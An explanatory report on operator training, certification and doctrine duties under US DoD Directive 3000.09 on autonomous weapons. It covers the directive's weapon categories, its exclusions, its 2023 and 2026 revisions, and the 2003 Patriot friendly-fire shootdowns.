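# Operator training requirements in DoD Directive 3000.09 and in British, Australian and NATO policy on autonomous weapons

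## What Directive 3000.09 is and why it deals with training

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the United States military's policy on weapons that can carry out some or all of an attack without an operator's help. The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect on 25 January 2023. It covers the design, testing, purchase and combat use of these weapons. Among other things, it requires the armed services to train operators, certify that they have done so, and write doctrine and procedures for each weapon.

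Directive 3000.09 deals with training because its central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to judge when and how to use force. They have little basis for that judgment if they do not know how a weapon will behave.

### Legal status

Directive 3000.09 is internal Pentagon policy, not a statute. It belongs to a class of documents called issuances, which also includes instructions and manuals. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Issuances Website*, issuances set out the department's policies, assign responsibilities, delegate authority and lay down procedures for carrying out federal law and presidential orders. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, approved the 2023 text. The department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, although a 2023 law requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days and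 to explain it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary may waive the senior review that certain autonomous weapons must otherwise pass.

The directive binds the department's own organisations, including the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations, the defense agencies and every other body inside the department. It does not list manufacturers, so the duties fall on the organisations that buy from them. Operators must follow the law of war regardless of the directive, and paragraph 1.2.b repeats that obligation for anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons.

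Since September 2025 the department has also used the name Department of War, which is why recent documents refer to a Secretary of War.

### The three categories of weapon

The directive sorts weapons mainly by what the operator decides, and much less by how advanced the software is.

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The directive's glossary defines selecting a target as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the Israeli Harpy as an early example, and calls it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The Harpy is a drone that has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s. Its crew decides where and when to launch it,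 and the drone finds the radar.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can also select and engage targets by itself, but its design lets an operator stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon malfunctions. For example, the Phalanx gun on US Navy ships has an automatic mode in which it detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can order it to cease fire.

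A semi-autonomous weapon system may track and rank targets, time the shot and home in on the target, but it may engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it dives into its target), were semi-autonomous. The drone could pursue a selected target after losing its data link, but an operator piloted it for most of the flight and gave up control only at the final dive.

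The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends largely on the term "specific target group." The Department of Defense gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example and excludes general classes, such as a model of tank. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance finds it, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. The wording does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If it does, humans have had very little role in selecting its targets.

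A weapon's category also depends on how people use it. Anduril, a US defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator who supervises and can intervene, which would make them operator-supervised autonomous weapons. But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator had to make the final decision on each target, so in practice crews reportedly used the drone as a semi-autonomous weapon. It can be hard for outsiders to establish how a weapon was used, as with the Turkish Kargu-2. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating forces without a data link to the operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes.

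Some "fire and forget" missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when no one is steering them. Under the directive's definition, they count as semi-autonomous because crews follow tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) that maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets the operator chose. If a crew has never learned those procedures, or ignores them, the missile may pick out a target that nobody selected.

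### Training, doctrine and TTPs

The directive repeatedly mentions training, doctrine and TTPs (tactics, techniques and procedures) together but defines none of them. In ordinary military usage, doctrine is a force's published principles for how it fights. TTPs are the more detailed written methods by which a unit uses a particular weapon. Training is the instruction and practice through which individuals and crews learn to apply both.

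For a ship's defensive gun, for example, doctrine would cover how guns, missiles and decoys work together to defend the ship, and who decides how ready they should be. TTPs would cover when the crew should switch the gun to automatic, which sectors to block while a helicopter is landing, and what to do about a doubtful radar track. In training, individual sailors learn to carry out those steps under pressure and learn how the gun behaves in heavy clutter or under jamming.

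Training, doctrine, and tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) can each fail even when the other two are sound. A unit may have excellent TTPs that its newest members have never practised, or a well-drilled crew may be following TTPs written for an older version of the software. The services prepare all three for their own weapons, while the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff publishes the joint doctrine that several services share.

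### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under paragraph 1.2.a, a weapon's design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The glossary does not define the phrase. Just Security reports that in 2016 the US Mission to the United Nations described the wording as intentionally vague, because the right level changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. The Congressional Research Service quotes a US government paper of August 2018 that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term". According to the paper, the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare, and even functions of a single weapon.

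According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgment in this sense requires broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. A person can make all of those decisions before launch.

Suppose a commander wants to use a drone that finds and attacks radars. The commander picks a stretch of coast, checks what is transmitting there, sets limits on where and for how long the drone can operate, and launches it. No person makes any choices after that. Whether the commander has exercised judgment depends on what the commander knew about how the drone would behave within those limits. For example, the commander needs to know whether it can distinguish an air-defence radar from one at a civilian airport, and what it does if the radar switches off halfway through the attack. A commander who knows this decides what to attack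 by setting the limits, rather than hoping the drone will attack the right targets.

This is why the standard depends so heavily on training, and the same reasoning underlies several of the directive's provisions. Paragraph 1.2.a.(1) lists training, doctrine, and tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) alongside hardware and software testing. Together they are meant to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work against an enemy who adapts, and that it will keep its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. Controls and displays must be readily understandable "to trained operators", so designers may assume that users have been trained. The glossary's list of causes of failure puts human error and faulty human-machine interaction first, before malfunctions and cyberattacks. The directive defines an unintended engagement by what commanders or operators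 meant to attack, so a weapon that performs exactly to its specification can still produce one if its crew expected it to do something else.

Training alone cannot satisfy paragraph 1.2.a, which is primarily a design requirement. A well-trained operator cannot stop an engagement if the weapon has no control for stopping it. The directive also does not formally define the level of judgment required, so instructors have no fixed level to teach towards and inspectors have none to measure against. The argument for this flexibility is that any fixed level would suit some weapons and be absurd for others. A gun crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while a commander planning a drone search may have hours. Instructors can at least teach the factors that Just Security lists as affecting the right level: the weapon's function, the time available to engage, the operating environment and the ways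 the weapon might fail.

### The "human in the loop" misreading

The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive, although many people believe the directive requires one, meaning a person who chooses or approves each target before the weapon attacks it. The phrase comes from a separate vocabulary, common in academic and press discussion, that roughly matches the Pentagon's categories. A human is "in the loop" with a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" with an operator-supervised one, and "out of the loop" when the weapon selects and engages targets unsupervised.

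Directive 3000.09 sets out how autonomous weapons can gain approval and does not require every weapon to have a human in the loop. Three senior officials must agree before formal development and again before fielding, though some defensive uses are exempt from this review. The Congressional Research Service notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit the development or employment of lethal autonomous weapons.

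The misreading has support inside the Pentagon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who said in June 2026 that the department maintains in the directive that an operator "has always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous capabilities. The official also said that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool. The statement about the loop is compatible with the directive if "in the loop" means only that some person decides to use the weapon and answers for the result, but wrong if it means that a person picks each target.

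Just Security interprets the directive as authorising no offensive, fully autonomous weapon at present. It says there are no known reports of the United States using one, but that the department has never directly denied doing so. The directive does not show whether the United States has fielded such a weapon, because it sets conditions for approval and does not list what officials have approved.

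The misreading also distorts ideas about what operators need to learn. Operators who approve each target must recognise targets and know when to distrust the machine's suggestion. A course built around those skills would leave out most of what operators need if they instead set limits and release the weapon, because they must then predict how it will behave throughout its search, in conditions that an enemy is trying to change.

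### History and the order to update the directive

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first version of the directive on 21 November 2012. That text, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), required the Department of Defense to reissue the directive, cancel it or certify it as current. In May 2017 the department made administrative changes to organisational titles and references. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the directive's ten-year term ran out at the end of 2022, and some leaders in the department had by then come to treat it as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous systems at all.

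The Department of Defense reissued the directive on 25 January 2023. The new version took account of advances in artificial intelligence, created a working group to support the senior reviews and clarified which office does what. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office in charge of the revision, called it "not a major policy change". The think tank CNAS called it the first major policy update since 2012 when introducing a copy annotated by Scharre (2023), who had led the group that drafted the original. The two descriptions are compatible, because the reissue was the largest revision so far but changed little of the substance.

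On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered an update to the directive in a memorandum on artificial intelligence in national security, known as NSPM-11. Section 3(a) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue the update. It also calls for a review every year to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle, though the ten-year term of the 2012 text had already set a slower one. Section 3(a) does not mention the directive's training duties, but a separate section orders a general AI curriculum for national security staff.

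Some Democrats in Congress fear that the administration wants to use the update to weaken safety protocols and human input. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He looked to Congress to protect the human role in decisions about force, and bills on the subject are pending there. CSIS argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. More people would presumably then need training.

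As of 5 December 2026, there is no public sign that the department has issued the update. The Department of War's list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still dated Directive 3000.09 to 25 January 2023 in a copy from 13 August 2026, but that was three weeks before the deadline. For the period since then, the evidence is the lack of press reports of an update. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, describes the Pentagon's timetable for a new command to bring together the military's drone efforts. The timetable includes a target date of 4 December for directing the services on career fields in robotics, but the article does not mention a new directive.

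The lack of a public announcement is weak evidence that the directive hasn't changed. The notice that the law requires goes to congressional committees, so a new text could be in force before the public sees it. Anyone relying on a paragraph number should check the Pentagon's list of directives first and cite the directive by its date.

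## Finding which training duties apply to a weapon

The training duties in Directive 3000.09 apply to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. A homing missile that is exempt from senior review still needs trained and certified operators. A programme office therefore has to establish first whether the directive covers its weapon. Whether the weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous mainly affects who must approve it and what its crews need to learn.

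### Who must do what

The table lists the training paragraphs in the text of 25 January 2023.

| Paragraph | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2.a.(1) | Nobody named | Establish training, doctrine and TTPs for the weapon in question |
| 2.4 | Under Secretary of Defense for Personnel and Readiness | Oversee and set policy for the training of individuals, units and staffs |
| 2.9.a.(1) | Secretaries of the military departments, the head of Special Operations Command, and directors of defense agencies and field activities | Develop and implement doctrine, TTPs and training, along with employment concepts and logistics |
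| 2.9.b.(7) | The same officials | Certify operators' training in the weapon's capabilities, doctrine and TTPs |
| 2.9.b.(8) | The same officials | Establish training, TTPs and doctrine, and review them periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do |
| 2.10.a and 2.10.c | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Develop joint TTPs and training, and publish joint doctrine |
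| 2.12.a | Combatant commanders | Use each weapon consistently with its operator training, as well as its design, testing, certification, doctrine, TTPs and approval |

Paragraph 1.2.a.(1) would be hard to enforce on its own because it does not say who is responsible, but section 2 of the directive assigns duties to specific offices. The Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness sets training policy for the whole department under a separate directive on military training, but the organisation that develops a weapon, usually one of the military departments (Army, Navy or Air Force), writes the course for it.

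If the Army is developing a loitering munition, it must produce the training and the tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) along with the hardware, and then certify that operators have completed the training. It must also periodically review the training, TTPs and doctrine, though the directive sets no interval. If several services will use the munition together, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is responsible for the joint doctrine and training.

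The certification duty covers only operators. Paragraph 2.9.b.(8) requires commanders to understand the weapon too, but no paragraph requires anyone to certify them. This matters most for weapons like the radar-hunting drone, where the commander's choice of area and time largely determines what the drone attacks. A service could certify every operator of that drone but deploy it under a commander who had never taken a course on it.

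The directive is also unclear about who certifies operators when one service develops a weapon and another uses it. In 2012 the Department of Defense told each service to certify operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, without limiting the duty to particular systems. The 2023 text applies the duty to "the systems in Paragraph 2.9.a", which covers designing and developing weapons. Read literally, this could make the Army responsible for certifying Marines who use a munition the Army developed. The new wording is more likely just a result of rearranging the text, and each service probably certifies its own people. Services that share a weapon would still do well to agree in writing on which one certifies its operators.

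Combatant commanders mostly receive crews that the services have already trained, and paragraph 2.12.a limits how they can use those crews. If a ship's crew has practised with its defensive gun only against missiles, a commander who wants to use the gun against small boats needs to arrange further training first.

These duties still apply when a weapon is fielded urgently. The Deputy Secretary's emergency waiver covers only the senior review (section 4 and paragraph 1.2.c), so the crew still needs certification. Paragraph 2.3.f also mentions certifying a workforce, but it concerns the staff who test weapons, and their certification does not qualify them as operators.

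### Offices created since 2023

The Pentagon has since created offices that do not appear in the directive's list of responsibilities. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* creates a manager who reports to the Deputy Secretary and directs the development, purchase and fielding of unmanned and autonomous systems. The manager's authority covers smaller aerial drones, ground robots and most uncrewed vessels, but not the largest existing acquisition programmes.

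The directive also binds the portfolio manager's office, but paragraph 2.9 makes the military departments, Special Operations Command, the defense agencies and the field activities responsible for certifying operators, and a portfolio manager is none of these. Most likely, the manager may decide which drone to buy and how fast to field it, while the service whose people fly it remains responsible for training them. This could cause problems if the drones arrive before the training course is ready.

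Vincent reports that the Pentagon wants its planned Autonomous Warfare Command to have "service-like authorities" and to reach its first operational capability by 1 October 2027. Officials planned to discuss those authorities with Congress by the end of 2026. They suggest in their memo that the Secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not legislate.

Special Operations Command is a combatant command, but paragraph 2.9 lists it with the military departments, so it must train and certify operators as well as use weapons properly. An Autonomous Warfare Command with comparable powers would presumably need the same listing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill for 2027 recommends a similar body, a robotics and autonomous systems command whose responsibilities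 would include joint training and doctrine. For now, the duties stay with the officials in the table.

### Changes in wording since 2012

The 2012 directive stated that testing, training, doctrine and TTPs "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, finish engagements when commanders and operators intend, and are robust enough to minimise failures. The 2023 text states that the same measures "will provide sufficient confidence" of this, which Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, calls "a softer requirement".

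It is softer but easier to defend, because no amount of training or testing can ensure that a weapon will behave as expected. Suppose a weapon and its crew complete 300 realistic trials without an unintended engagement. If the trials are independent and conditions stay the same, the testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate of unintended engagements is below about 1%. In combat, the enemy will also try to change the conditions.

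Applying "sufficient" to crews requires a number, or at least a method for reaching one, and the directive provides neither. Under paragraph 2.3.b, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the performance of autonomy in weapons. Scharre expects these to help determine how safe an autonomous weapon must be. The directive does not require an equivalent threshold for operators, so a service might have a minimum standard for its software but none for the people who use it.

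The glossary relaxes the standard further by defining minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, not avoiding all risk by never attacking. The 2012 text had no such definition.

Other changes in 2023 asked more of training:

- The general rule now calls for training, doctrine and TTPs "applicable to the system in question". The 2012 rule did not contain those words, so a service could more easily have argued that a general course on drones was enough.
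- Weapons must now complete engagements within an intended geographic area, where the 2012 text mentioned only time. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on both. Someone has to set those limits for each mission, and has to know how.
- Certified operators must now have training that prepares them to follow rules of engagement "reasonably expected to be applicable", as well as those already in force. A crew that trains at home under peacetime rules therefore needs some preparation for the rules it is likely to meet abroad.
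- The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff gained an explicit duty to develop joint training and TTPs. In 2012 the Chairman's list included joint doctrine but not training.
- An "operator" is now anyone who operates a platform or weapon system. The 2012 definition mentioned only weapon systems, which left more doubt about, for example, a person who steers an armed robot boat but does not control its gun.

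The current directive otherwise repeats, almost word for word, the 2012 duty to certify operators and the 2012 paragraphs on Personnel and Readiness and on combatant commanders. The Department of Defense's 2017 administrative changes did not alter the training duties. A document that cites "Enclosure 4, paragraph 8.a.(5)" for operator certification is relying on the cancelled 2012 directive. The current equivalent is paragraph 2.9.b.(7).

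There is no published 2026 text to compare, but some of the political argument about the update bears on training. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the president's order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could put US troops, allies and partners at risk. He asked how the department would mitigate the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Faster fielding would also leave the services less time to write courses and certify crews.

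The Senate committee's draft bill, by contrast, would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", as the Arms Control Association quotes it. The directive requires weapon designs that *allow* people to exercise judgment. A designer can provide the controls, but whether people use judgment depends much more on their training and the time they have. If Congress enacted this wording, the training duties would probably matter more than they do now.

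### What falls outside the directive

Paragraph 1.1.b excludes seven kinds of system from the directive and therefore from its training duties: cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually, mines, unexploded ordnance, and systems that are not weapon systems. Other rules may still require the services to train people on them.

DoD Directive 3000.09 does not cover unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone without weapons, even if the drone flies itself, finds vehicles and reports them. If a unit arms the drone, this exclusion no longer applies.

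A modest software change can bring a small attack drone under the directive. A drone that a pilot steers by video link until impact probably counts as a manually guided munition, like a wire-guided missile, and so falls outside the directive. If the unit adds software that keeps the drone on its chosen target when the link fails, the drone provides its own terminal guidance, which the glossary lists as a feature of semi-autonomous weapons. The service then has to certify the pilot's training.

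Ukraine used drones with this kind of software in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal. A US unit with the same equipment would have to meet the training duties in paragraph 2.9.

Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, which separate policies and treaties cover. Without the exclusion, mines would come close to the definition of an autonomous weapon, since a mine attacks whatever sets it off, perhaps months after the person who laid it has gone. The exclusion is hard to apply to some weapons because the directive covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically but does not define a mine. The US Navy's former Captor mine, for example, was moored and released a homing torpedo when it detected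 a submarine. A programme office with a similar weapon could ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which advises the services on whether a weapon needs senior review, whether the exclusion applies.

The directive's cyber exclusion exempts software that attacks computer networks, even if the software picks its own targets. The exclusion does not apply to the software inside a missile or a drone, because that software is part of a weapon system and operators need to understand how it behaves.

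The exclusion of systems that are not weapons is the most disputed, because it leaves out most decision-support systems. Such software might combine satellite images with intercepted signals and recommend buildings to strike. The Department of Defense wrote this exclusion into the directive in 2023, but the 2012 version already covered only weapon systems.

A headquarters might use AI to rank buildings as targets, after which an officer approves one and a howitzer crew fires unguided shells at it. Directive 3000.09 imposes no training duty on anyone involved, because the software is not a weapon system and the shells are unguided. This is so even though the software may have influenced the choice of target more than any homing missile would. The officer could approve the target without ever having learned how often the software is wrong, and this would not breach the directive.

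It is sometimes unclear whether a computer or software tool is part of a weapon system. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which has long included the related equipment and personnel that a weapon needs to operate. A fire-control computer built into an air-defence battery is clearly part of a weapon system. A general planning tool at headquarters probably is not, but a tool that sends target coordinates straight to a launcher could be classified either way.

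CSIS's proposal to treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system would settle such cases. Just Security finds it unclear where the Pentagon's definitions would place what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would plan, test and carry out multi-step actions. The case for including such software is strong where it executes part of an attack. Including software that only sorts information would extend the training duties to a very large number of analysts and planners, and weapon-specific certification would not suit many of them.

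Some training requirements do apply to users of decision-support software. The department's ethical principles for AI call for "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology. Section 5(c) of the White House memorandum sets a deadline of 3 October 2026 for its general AI curriculum, which must cover the capabilities and limitations of AI systems. Both are much more general than paragraph 2.9.b.(7), which requires certified training on a particular weapon.

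### How procedures decide a weapon's category

If the directive covers a weapon, the crew's procedures may determine whether it counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous. The clearest case is the lock-on-after-launch missile, whose seeker (the sensor in its nose) switches on near the target's expected position and searches an area the glossary calls the "acquisition basket". If that area contains several vehicles, the seeker may lock on to any of them.

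The missile still counts as semi-autonomous because of the tactics, techniques and procedures meant to keep other objects out of the area its seeker searches. In effect, the operator selects the target by making sure that the seeker will find nothing else. Scharre notes that this definition did not change in substance in 2023.

A simple calculation illustrates how much the procedure can matter. Suppose there are on average 0.05 other objects per square kilometre that the seeker could mistake for the target, or one for every 20 square kilometres. Assume also that these objects lie at random, each independently of the rest. The number of them in a search area then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of finding at least one is:

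1 − exp(−density × area)

For a search area of 4 square kilometres, density times area is 0.2, and the chance is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%. If a procedure cuts the area to 1 square kilometre, the chance falls to 1 − exp(−0.05), or about 5%.

The seeker may not attack another object even if one is in the area. If the intended target is also there and the seeker picks at random from everything it finds, the chance of a wrong choice is about 9% in the larger area and 2.5% in the smaller one. A wrong choice would be less likely if the seeker could tell a tank from a lorry, and more likely if the enemy put out decoys.

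The risk also builds up over repeated launches. Over 20 launches in similar conditions, the chance that at least one search area contains another object is about 98% with the larger area and 63% with the smaller. The directive sets no limit on this probability. It calls for TTPs that "maximize" the chance of a clean search area, but in a crowded place even the best procedure may leave that chance low.

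The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that vehicles are placed at random. Both vehicles and military targets follow roads and gather in towns. If the target is on a road where other traffic is ten times as dense as the average, a search area of 1 square kilometre has a 39% chance of containing another vehicle. A crew that used the average figure there would badly underestimate the risk. Good TTPs would therefore include checking the traffic around the target, and good training would have crews practise it.

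Shrinking the search area also makes it easier for the target to escape. If the area is a circle centred on the target's last known position, a vehicle moving directly away at 30 kilometres an hour leaves a 4 square kilometre circle in about two and a quarter minutes and a 1 square kilometre circle in just over one minute. A crew using the smaller area therefore needs a position that will still be very recent when the missile arrives, and must know when to hold fire because its information is too old.

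The same arithmetic shows why Just Security's example of the scattered tank formation is difficult. After 20 minutes at 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where the reconnaissance aircraft saw it, an area of about 314 square kilometres. At the density assumed above, that area would contain around 16 other objects. A procedure that depends on a nearly empty search area cannot work there, so the swarm would have to distinguish the selected tanks from everything else by itself.

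### When crews have not learned the procedure

In the example, a crew that never learned to reduce the search area from 4 square kilometres to 1 runs the higher risk, even though the missile works properly. If the missile then hits a lorry that nobody selected, that is an unintended engagement.

It is harder to say whether the missile also stops being semi-autonomous. One crew's mistake probably does not change the category, because the definition refers to what a weapon "is intended to" engage. The service still intended the missile to hit only selected targets and had a procedure for achieving that.

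The case for treating the missile as semi-autonomous is weaker if the service never wrote the procedure or never taught it. The glossary counts these missiles as semi-autonomous because they rely on TTPs, and a missile cannot rely on TTPs that its crews do not know. On that reading, the service is fielding a weapon that selects its own targets within the search area. The missile might then need senior review, during which officials would examine the training. Under paragraph 2.12.c, combatant commanders also need specific approval to use a weapon that is not exempt from review.

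The directive does not state this consequence. A service could argue that its intention is enough, but then the reference to TTPs would have no effect. An inspector checking a homing missile's category should therefore ask for the training records as well as the technical description.

### Weapons that policy keeps semi-autonomous

Just Security goes further, contending that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but that militaries field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". A lock-on-after-launch missile needs procedures because its seeker cannot identify which target the operator intended. But the weapons Just Security refers to could find and attack targets without an operator choosing them, and operators still have a role because the military has decided to keep it.

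If that is right, training has an even larger role. Operators of such a weapon have to know which functions they may use and resist using the others when they are short of time or have lost contact with headquarters. A new operator who does not know the policy could turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one by selecting an automatic mode on the screen.

Just Security's main example, Anduril's Altius drone, supports the claim only in part. The article attributes the operator's final say to both system design and standard operating procedure, so policy may not be the only reason for it. The account from Anduril's chief executive also gives little detail about how individual units have set up their drones. The general point still holds, because software can make a weapon's category depend on its settings.

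The 2023 directive deals with part of this problem. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". Scharre gives the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air-defence system as examples of weapons with several modes, and reads the new wording to mean that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs review. The word "intended" still leaves room for doubt, because a service could say its drone has the necessary software but it does not intend anyone to use it.

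The 2012 text required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to make sure that a weapon which lost communications would not select and attack new targets by itself. The 2023 text no longer states this rule separately. A drone whose makers intended it to select and attack new targets after losing communications would still fall outside the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. But without the separate rule, more depends on that definition and on operators knowing how their drone behaves when the link fails.

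Paragraph 2.2.b provides a place to record such decisions. It requires acquisition guidance to make programmes document, before formal development and again before fielding, why a weapon is exempt from senior review. Scharre describes this as creating a box for programmes to check. If an exemption depends on TTPs or on a disabled mode, the programme should name the TTPs or the setting in that document and identify the course that teaches them. Otherwise a unit could later change the procedure without realising that the weapon's category depended on it.

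## Deciding what operators must be taught

Under paragraph 2.9.b.(8) of Directive 3000.09, training must aim for operators and commanders to understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a weapon's autonomy under realistic conditions, including what an enemy may do to it. The directive does not contain a syllabus, so each service has to write its own lessons, although other paragraphs name most of the subjects.

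### A syllabus drawn from the directive

The table shows what a course might cover for the radar-hunting drone in the earlier examples.

| Subject | What operators need | What commanders need |
|---|---|---|
| Division of work | Which steps the drone carries out alone and which the crew must do, such as entering the search area | Which decisions nobody can revisit after launch |
| Target selection | Which signals the drone looks for and what makes it reject one | Which civilian or friendly radars in the area resemble the target |
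| Test conditions | Whether today's weather, terrain and radio traffic resemble the trials | How far the planned operation departs from the trials |
| Failure | Signs of a fault or lost link, and what the drone does next | How often each failure happened in trials and what harm it could do |
| Deception | How the drone reacts to decoys, jamming and radars that switch off | How an enemy might adapt after seeing several attacks |
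| Starting and stopping | The steps for arming and recalling the drone, and the point after which recall is impossible | Who may order a recall and how long the order takes to reach the crew |
| Law and rules of engagement | When to delay or refuse a launch | Whether the chosen area, time and targets are lawful |

Paragraph 1.2.a.(3) of the directive is the source for two topics: the division of work between operator and system, and starting and stopping the weapon. It calls for an interface that shows which actions the operator must perform and which the system will, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Paragraph 2.9.b.(7) supplies the legal subjects and adds weapon safety rules. For failure and deception, the directive's glossary lists causes that include degraded communications, coding errors, tampering in the supply chain, jamming, false signals, decoys and unforeseen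 situations.

The directive does not require the services to teach crews how their weapon was tested. But paragraph 2.9.b.(3) requires them to monitor whether the operating environment has changed enough to need more testing. Crews will often be the first to see such a change, and they can recognise it only if they know what the trials covered. If a drone passed its trials over desert, its crew should know to ask for advice before using it over a port full of ships' radars.

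Courses can easily describe a weapon's limitations too vaguely. Telling a crew that a drone "may confuse similar radars" gives them little to act on. Suppose the drone chose the wrong radar in 3 of 60 trials, and all three mistakes happened when two radars stood within 2 kilometres of each other. A crew that knows this can check the map for such pairs before launch. The people who write the course therefore need the full test reports, including the failures.

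Commanders and operators need different training because they make decisions at different times. A drone commander's course would deal mostly with maps, test results and the law. The operator of a ship's defensive gun needs long practice at the console to notice at once when the gun is tracking a friendly helicopter.

Operators and commanders also have to understand each other's roles. Under paragraph 1.2.a.(1), a weapon that cannot keep an engagement within the intended time, area and other limits must either end it or obtain more input from the operator. An operator who receives such a request needs to know what the commander was trying to achieve, and the commander needs to know that the operator may have no time to ask.

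### How interface design depends on training

Paragraph 1.2.a.(3) of DoD Directive 3000.09 requires only that "trained operators" can readily understand the interface, so designers can rely on what operators learn in training. An air-defence console, for example, can use compact symbols the crew has already learned and leave out explanations that would slow an expert down.

An interface that relies on training is incomplete until the course exists. Suppose an amber border around a symbol means that the computer has classified an aircraft from its flight path alone, without an identification signal. That is a reasonable design if every operator learns what the border means. If the course leaves it out, crews will see a coloured line and ignore it. The interface then no longer meets paragraph 1.2.a.(3), even though the software hasn't changed.

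Paragraph 4.1.d.(1) requires the senior officials who review certain autonomous weapons before fielding to verify that interfaces, doctrine, training, and tactics, techniques and procedures "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate levels of human judgment. The officials therefore have to consider the interface and the training together. A fair demonstration would use people who have taken the same course as ordinary crews. Using the manufacturer's engineers, or operators with months of extra coaching, would make the interface look clearer than it will be in service.

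The wording also allows developers to add a lesson instead of redesigning a display that trial crews misread. This is tempting because a redesign takes time and money, while a lesson appears to cost little. The US Army relied on added training in this way for years with its Patriot air-defence system.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computers classify them, and the crew sees the results as icons on a screen. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot units carried out eleven engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. In the other two, they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

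The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) is the fullest public account of the Tornado's loss. The aircraft was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait before dawn on 23 March and had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on its radar display that indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, got no reply, and fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

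The crew had followed the self-defence rules of engagement then in force. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

The second aircraft lost was the F/A-18, which Patriot misclassified as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents. It also counted a third case of friendly fire, in which a US aircraft attacked a Patriot battery.

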